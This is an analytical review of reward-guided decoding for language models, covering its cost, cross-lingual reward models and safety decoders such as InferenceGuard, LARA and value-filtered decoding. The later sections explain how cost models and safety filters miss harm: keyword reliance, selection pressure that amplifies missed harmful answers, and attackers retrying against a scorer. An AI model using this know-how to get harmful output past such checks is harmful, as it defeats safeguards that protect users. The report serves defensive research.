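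Wang and colleagues measured the time per question on A100 GPUs. Energy-Based Decoding took 8 to 22 times as long as ordinary decoding on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, depending on the model. On open-ended tasks it took 20 to 35 times as long, or between 3 and 15 minutes per question. The speed-ups emphasised in the paper are relative to Power Sampling, which is even slower. The researchers did not use software that generates many answers together, so a well-optimised server could be faster.

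Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning run took 320 GPU-days. With Qwen2.5-7B, Energy-Based Decoding adds 196 seconds of GPU time per open-ended question, so it would use the same amount after about 141,000 questions. This gives another rough break-even point, but only its order of magnitude is meaningful because the two projects used different hardware and tasks.

Limited GPU memory can rule out a method even when the user has enough time to run it, because the reward model normally shares the GPU with the language model. For Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, peak memory use was 29.6 GB with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 16.4 GB with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.2% with the larger model and 72.0% with the smaller, but only the setup with the smaller model would fit on a 24 GB graphics card. The smaller model also did better on programming,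 at 62.2% against 50.0%, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used it for their main experiments and chose the settings to suit it.

Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 GB for 7 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. This is often the main obstacle for small groups, and both steering and adapters avoid it.

### Can steering replace post-training?

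A pre-trained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning. Energy-Based Decoding tests how much of this change a frozen pre-trained model can reproduce with a reward model alone.

Wang and colleagues tested five pre-trained models and their post-trained versions on 1,000 questions, then calculated the correlation between which questions each pair got right. A correlation of 1 would mean that both versions got exactly the same questions right. Steering the pre-trained models raised the average correlation from 0.256 to 0.385. Llama-3-8B had the largest increase, from 0.112 to 0.307, and Olmo-3-7B had the highest final correlation, 0.512. Steered models are therefore more like their post-trained versions, but the two still differ on many of the questions they get right. On some benchmarks,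 the steered models matched the post-trained versions' scores.

Part of the increase probably comes from answers in a format the grader can process, since the mathematics benchmark requires a boxed final answer and pre-trained models often don't give one. Wang and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B before and after brief fine-tuning on one of two small datasets. Dolly contains general instructions with answers, and Hybrid has 10,000 selected examples, including mathematics and programming.

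| Fine-tuning | Boxed answers, unsteered | Boxed answers, steered | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Dolly | 51.0% | 73.0% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| Hybrid | 54.0% | 72.0% | 4.6% | 15.0% |

Without fine-tuning, steering made the model produce many more boxed answers to mathematics problems, but nearly all were wrong. Fine-tuning on either small dataset raised accuracy more than steering did, and combining the two worked far better than either alone. In programming, however, steered accuracy was slightly higher before fine-tuning (47.6%) than after it (about 46%). If a developer can do a little fine-tuning, it usually makes sense to do that first and then consider steering.

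The main results do not compare the method with best-of-N, so it is unclear how much the revisions add to simple selection. In a search over settings, increasing the number of initial candidates from 4 to 25 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%, more than any other change. The main results also lack a comparison with putting good examples in the prompt, although Pan and colleagues describe earlier work in which three examples and a system prompt brought pre-trained models close to fine-tuned ones. Post-trained versions of these five models are freely available. For most users, steering a pre-trained model makes sense only if no suitable post-trained version exists or if they want to study the pre-trained model itself.

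### Borrowing a reward model from another language

When preference data is scarce, steering helps mainly by letting developers reuse an existing reward model. This matters most for languages other than English, which have much less preference data.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to choose among 64 answers in another. It tested summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese with a 3.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often PaLM-2-L, the language model used as judge, preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one.

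| Language of the summaries | Reward model in the same language | English reward model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The English reward model did better in all five languages. But it was trained on about 14,000 rated summaries, compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for each of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Transfer failed in four of the 30 pairs of different languages, with win rates below 50%. All four used Russian or Vietnamese reward models to select German or English summaries.

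The average win rate over the 30 pairs was 58.8%. Translating the training data and building a reward model in the target language gave 57.5%, so the extra work brought no benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns spurious patterns in the words of its own language, and that a foreign-language reward model is less likely to reward them. Their direct evidence is weak, because a simple word-count formula explained almost as much of the variation in scores in other languages (63%) as in the reward model's own language (65%).

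They also tested dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, and asked people to judge some of the results. People preferred the English answers selected by a Spanish reward model 71% of the time, but preferred the Spanish answers selected by an English reward model only 52% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in data size by training reward models on either 86,000 English comparisons or machine translations of the same comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model was more accurate on average when trained in English than when trained in the target language, by 4.3 points for Spanish and Korean, 4.6 for Chinese and 6.0 for Italian. But on ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained model was right only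 54.7% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 68.7% for the Chinese-trained one. The paper then used the reward models to choose data for DPO, so its results do not directly measure steering.

### Languages with very little data

*Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) covered nine languages in its main test, including some with fewer resources, such as Punjabi and Telugu. Reward models trained only on English preferences selected from up to 100 answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the results. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the win rate exceeded the loss rate by more than 20 percentage points for all six language models, and by more than 35 points for the two Llama models. Most of the gain came from the first 25 samples. These figures are averages over all the languages, so strong results in Chinese or Portuguese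 could hide weak ones in Punjabi.

Choosing the most fluent answer, measured by its probability under a pre-trained model, also helped on these open-ended prompts. On mathematics and programming, the reward models still helped, but choosing by fluency did not reliably help. If the model writes a language poorly, much of the benefit of selection may come from avoiding garbled text, which does not require a reward model.

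The best of 100 answers from Llama-3 8B was worse than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version, even though generating the 100 answers takes about 11 times as much computation. If the larger model fits in memory, it is the better use of scarce compute.

The evidence is more worrying for languages with very little text. *Relic* (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter safety reward model a harmful request with a safe and an unsafe response in English, Hindi and Bodo, a language of northeast India. In Bodo, the unsafe responses scored higher than the safe ones. Selecting Bodo responses by this score would be worse than not steering. The paper proposes adding a few good examples to the reward model's input, which requires much less data than retraining.

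Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used reward models to score professional translations of the same answers in 23 languages. The models gave higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text. English answers scored lowest. With one threshold for all languages, the share of accepted answers differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, even though pairwise accuracy was often above 90%. One reward model scored the same poor answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

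Such a shift in the zero point can cause errors in methods with a fixed target score, such as Cascade Reward Sampling. It affects best-of-N only if the base model sometimes replies in the wrong language, because language would then spuriously influence how the replies are ranked. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher when the underlying model was more uncertain about the text, but uncertainty did not fully explain the difference between languages.

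Reward models are weakest in languages where data is scarce. They have few human comparisons to learn from, and their base model was pre-trained on little text in the language, so it may miss differences that a speaker would notice. *mR3* (2025), which trained reward models for 72 languages, found a significant improvement when the training set grew to 100,000 examples, which is still only about 1,400 per language. There may also be too few labelled answers to detect the reward model's errors.

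The base model is usually weaker in such a language too, so scoring errors do more harm. Under the lower bound of Huang and colleagues, the unavoidable loss quadruples when the reward error doubles and the probability of an ideal answer falls by three quarters. Wu and colleagues saw a related problem when they fine-tuned their summariser on translated examples instead of original ones. Both the summariser and its best-of-64 results got worse.

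Fine-tuning also causes problems in low-resource languages. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on a low-resource language often makes a model forget general skills. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model reduced correctness and fluency more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For the low-resource languages, translation worked better than having the model answer in the original language. A developer could combine translation with steering by using an English reward model to choose among English answers, then translating only the chosen one. This avoids scoring text in the low-resource language, but translation errors would remain.

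### Use in products

*Towards Typologically Aware Rescoring to Mitigate Unfaithfulness in Lower-Resource Languages* (2025) notes that reranking a larger model's outputs with a small rescoring model is common in machine translation and speech recognition. Developers have used such models for lower-resource languages for years because the models need relatively little training data.

There is little public evidence about reward-guided decoding in commercial language models. Published studies mostly report benchmark results from research systems, and companies rarely describe their decoders in detail. The method may be more common than it appears from the literature, because users cannot tell from a single answer whether a server generated several and discarded the rest. Cost per query and waiting time on a busy server would be better measures of its practical value than the number of model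 passes in a laboratory test.

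## Is it safe to rely on steering where mistakes are dangerous?

Developers can also use steering to keep a model from giving harmful answers. Most such methods use the reward model to rate how helpful an answer is and add a second model, the cost model, to rate how harmful it is. The decoder then looks for helpful answers whose harm score stays within a limit. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but each holds only under certain conditions.

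### Protection outside the weights

Putting the protection in the decoder has practical advantages. A developer can tighten a limit or swap in a different cost model without retraining the language model. The decoder can log every intervention, including the rejected text and its score, so auditors can check individual decisions. Because the original model is unchanged, the developer can run it on the same prompt to see what the steering changed, or go back to it if the steering causes problems.

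Changing a limit is quick, but adding a rule against a new kind of harm requires new labelled examples and usually a retrained cost model. The log is incomplete because it lists only the harm the scorer detected.

The main argument against relying on steering is that the protection disappears when the model runs without the decoder. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run it that way, and a company could do so by accident when it moves the model to new software. How much safety is lost depends on the base model. In tests of InferenceGuard, a decoder with a safety budget, 91% of answers from Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, counted as safe with the decoder and 29% without it. For Beaver-7B, which has had safety training, the figures were 100% and 76%. Where mistakes are dangerous, steering therefore makes more sense as an addition to safety training than as a replacement for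 it.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) notes that protection in the weights can also be lost, because fine-tuning a model for a specialist field erodes its safety training. But switching off a decoder is easier because, unlike fine-tuning, it requires no data or computation.

### InferenceGuard: a safety budget for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, introduce InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a budget of 10 cost points:

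1. The base model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The decoder subtracts the cost of each continuation from the remaining budget. A draft that has used up its budget gets a large penalty in place of its helpfulness score.
3. If every continuation fails, the decoder tries once more and blocks the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.
4. The decoder keeps the best 32 drafts and repeats these steps until the answers are complete. It then returns the best one.

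A draft that is within budget so far may still exceed it by the end. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a critic, a network with 0.7 billion parameters that reads the base model's internal state. It predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. A draft gets the penalty unless the critic predicts that it will stay within budget.

The paper proves that the ideal version of this method stays within budget with probability 1. In the proof, the penalty for exceeding the budget grows to infinity, so any strategy with a chance of exceeding it has an infinite expected penalty. The best possible strategy therefore stays within budget, provided that some strategy has a finite expected penalty. This guarantee doesn't cover the actual decoder, which examines a limited number of drafts and returns the best it has found, even if all of them are over budget.

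Ji and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety prompts. The table shows the share of answers within budget and the average reward. Best-of-200 and beam search, which keeps several drafts, used the same budget rule.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, within budget | Alpaca-7B, reward | Beaver-7B, within budget | Beaver-7B, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
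| ARGS with only the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| Best-of-200 | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

With Beaver-7B, ordinary beam search did almost as well as InferenceGuard. With Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard did much better, probably mostly because of the second attempt, since the version without the critic already reached 88.1%. Generating an answer took 71 seconds for Alpaca-7B and 39 for Beaver-7B, compared with about one second without steering. ARGS answers could stay within budget and still be useless. Many were very short, and some published examples are incoherent or break off mid-sentence.

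The same cost model steered the text and measured the safety rate. A rate of 100% therefore means that no answer had a total cost above 10, but some answers could still be harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examined the type of cost model that InferenceGuard uses and found that it reacts to keywords. On a scale where higher means more harmful, it gave 0.80 to a harmless reply about a lock-picking scene in a novel and 0.70 to a refusal to help someone obtain government data. It can also pass harmful answers that avoid the usual keywords.

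Pandit and colleagues trace some of these errors to training on pairs of answers. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe". The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer into the unsafe range just because the other answers are even more harmless. Pandit and colleagues propose a competing cost model, so their examples may not be typical, but the examples show why a fixed budget may not provide the same level of safety for every prompt.

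### LARA: one penalty weight for all prompts

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limits the average cost over all answers instead of the cost of each one. Among the distributions that meet the limit, the one that best balances reward against the KL penalty is a tilted distribution with the combined score

r(x,y) − μ × c(x,y)

where c is the cost and μ is a penalty weight that is the same for every prompt. LARA estimates μ as follows:

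1. Sample 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts from the base model, and score their reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of μ, weight each prompt's answers by exp(λ × combined score) and calculate the average cost.
3. Raise μ if the average is above the limit and lower it if the average is below. The average cost never rises with μ, so a binary search finds the right value.
4. Repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and take the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious estimate. This takes about two minutes.

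A limit on the average cost allows harmful answers as long as enough harmless ones offset them. Suppose a prompt has two answers that are equally likely before steering. A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 1 and no penalty, A appears 73% of the time and the average cost is 0.46. Setting the penalty weight μ to about 1.05 lowers the average cost to −0.5, but A still appears 25% of the time.

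The InferenceGuard experiments show that average cost can be misleading. With Alpaca-7B, best-of-500 with a fixed penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard (−1.44 against −1.01), but only 54% of its answers stayed within budget, compared with 91% for InferenceGuard.

The LARA experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The table shows the best-of-20 results for the Llama model.

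| Limit on average cost | Penalty weight μ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Best-of-20 met every limit that was feasible for the base model. Near the edge of what is feasible, μ rises steeply and the reward has little influence. The theory is exact for the tilted distribution, approximate for best-of-N and only a heuristic for token-level decoders. With this penalty, ARGS and PARGS produced less harmful text, but a separate reward model rated it less helpful than the unsteered model's text.

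The evidence that the penalty improves safety depends on the judge. On 1,024 test prompts, a separate cost model rated the best-of-20 answers as highly harmful without the penalty and much less harmful with it. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings were nearly the same with no penalty, with the calibrated μ of 0.6 and with a μ of 2. The paper argues that GPT-4o-mini does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. The cost model used for judging may also share errors with the one used for steering, because they learned from closely related data. Human ratings could settle the question, but the paper has none. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the language model with a reward and a cost model, had the best overall results under both kinds of judge.

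LARA's guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling the calibration prompts. If users ask riskier questions, the same μ may leave the average cost above the limit. The cautious estimate in step 4 allows for chance variation in the calibration sample, but not for kinds of prompts that the sample lacks.

### Value-filtered decoding: removing risky tokens

Steering can also damage answers that were already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to limit these needless interventions. A small network reads the base model's internal state and estimates the probability that the base model will finish the answer safely from a given prefix. This probability is the prefix's value. At each position, the decoder draws a token from the base model and accepts it if the value with that token added is at least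 a threshold c. Otherwise it draws 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

The filter leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the filter removes the last, the others rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. Tilting would change the relative probabilities of all three, even if the first two were safe.

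With an exact value function, and if at least one token always passes, the filtered answers are on average at least as safe as the base model's. Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on needless interventions. Among answers that the base model would finish safely, the estimated odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, stay the same on average from one token to the next. The odds therefore have at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times their starting value. If the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, the odds start at 1/9. For V to fall below c = 0.5, the odds must exceed 1, which is nine times their starting value, so this happens in at most 11% of the safe answers. With c = 0.2, the limit is 2.8%.

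Since the true value function is unknown, the researchers set c with calibration data. They collect safe answers from the base model and record the lowest estimated value in each. With 860 safe answers and a target of 5%, c is the 43rd-lowest of these values. If new prompts and answers resemble the calibration data, the probability of intervening in a new safe answer is then at most 5%, however poor the value estimates are.

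This guarantee covers needless interventions but not missed harm. A value function that returned 0.9 for every text would satisfy it, because the decoder would never intervene.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The table shows the share of harmless answers in one of their experiments, and its last column gives the target for needless interventions. The steered results have margins of error of about 3 to 6 points.

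| Dataset | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Safe answers the filter may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter removed about half to three quarters of the harmful answers, but only when it was allowed to change a large share of the safe ones. The comparison with Controlled Decoding is less informative because the researchers matched the two methods by a theoretical criterion, which gave Controlled Decoding the weakest of the five strengths they had tried. At similar levels of harmlessness, the filter's answers were about as helpful as those of other decoders, and sometimes more so.

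Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the decoder can learn the judge's mistakes without affecting its measured safety rate. Llama's judgments matched the researchers' on 91.4% of 280 answers, after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to improve agreement.

In two published examples, the unsteered answer was safe and the filtered one was harmful. In both, the model began by discouraging the request, then gave the information after the filter changed a token. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about averages and assumes an exact value function. Adding random noise to the values did little damage in most tests, but random noise partly averages out over an answer, whereas a value function that fails to recognise some kind of harm can be wrong at every token.

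### How harm can remain at a safety rate of 100%

It is hard to give a formal guarantee for the cost model itself. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on classifiers that screen language model output, points out that "harmful behavior" has no natural mathematical definition for text. Such classifiers can do well in tests and still have no formal guarantee.

Suppose 20% of the base model's answers to a set of risky prompts are harmful, and the cost model misses 5% of the harmful answers and passes all the safe ones. Of every 100 answers, 80 safe ones and one harmful one pass. If the decoder returns only answers that pass, the safety rate according to the cost model is 100%, but one returned answer in 81, or 1.2%, is harmful. This is a big improvement on 20%, but still amounts to about 12,000 harmful answers per million returned.

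If the decoder also picks the most helpful of the answers that pass, the share can rise. When a user asks for something harmful, an answer that complies may look more helpful than a refusal. Einbinder and colleagues' helpfulness judge, for example, had instructions to count refusals as unhelpful. In the worst case, every missed harmful answer outscores every safe one:

| Passing answers to choose from | Safety rate by the cost model | Harmful answers, worst case |
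|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 4.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 18% |
| 64 | 100% | 55% |

Selecting from 16 answers undoes nearly all the benefit of the screening, and selecting from 64 makes the output far more harmful than the unsteered model's. As with stock phrases, the damage is smaller when harmful answers have a smaller scoring advantage. If they score no higher than safe ones, the share of harmful answers stays at 1.2%. Pessimistic selection would also limit the increase.

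To detect this problem, developers need people or an independent judge to check answers that passed the cost model under the same selection strength as in actual use. When no candidate meets the limit, InferenceGuard and value-filtered decoding both return the best candidate they have. Where mistakes are dangerous, a fixed refusal or a referral to a person would be safer.

### Hostile prompts

Guarantees based on calibration data apply to typical prompts, but attackers look for unusual prompts on which the scorer fails, and they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of producing a harmful answer and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is about 70%. Safety therefore depends on limiting repeated requests and monitoring accounts as well as on the decoder.

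Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work. GGRO, the decoder that uses the reward's gradient, was tested against one type of attack, and about a quarter of the attempts still succeeded with the best setup.

### Medicine and other regulated fields

The papers on LARA and InferenceGuard mention medicine and law as fields where safety matters, but report no tests in either. Their experiments, like those on value-filtered decoding, use general collections of prompts about harmful or sensitive subjects. A cost model trained on such data learns to detect insults, threats and help with crime. A wrong drug dose in a polite, fluent answer has none of these features, so the cost model may well give it a low cost.

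*InferAligner* (Wang et al., 2024) steered specialist models for medicine, finance and mathematics by adding vectors taken from a safety-trained model to their internal activations. This greatly reduced the success of harmful instructions, with almost no loss of performance on the specialist tasks. ALIGNBEAM repairs the safety of specialist models by blending their token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model. Neither method uses a reward model. These results suggest that decoding-time methods can make a specialist model refuse harmful requests, but they don't show that a reward model can detect dangerous errors in medical advice.

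A convincing test of steering in medicine would have clinicians check many steered answers for errors that could hurt a patient. If they found none in 1,000 answers, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers with no such errors.
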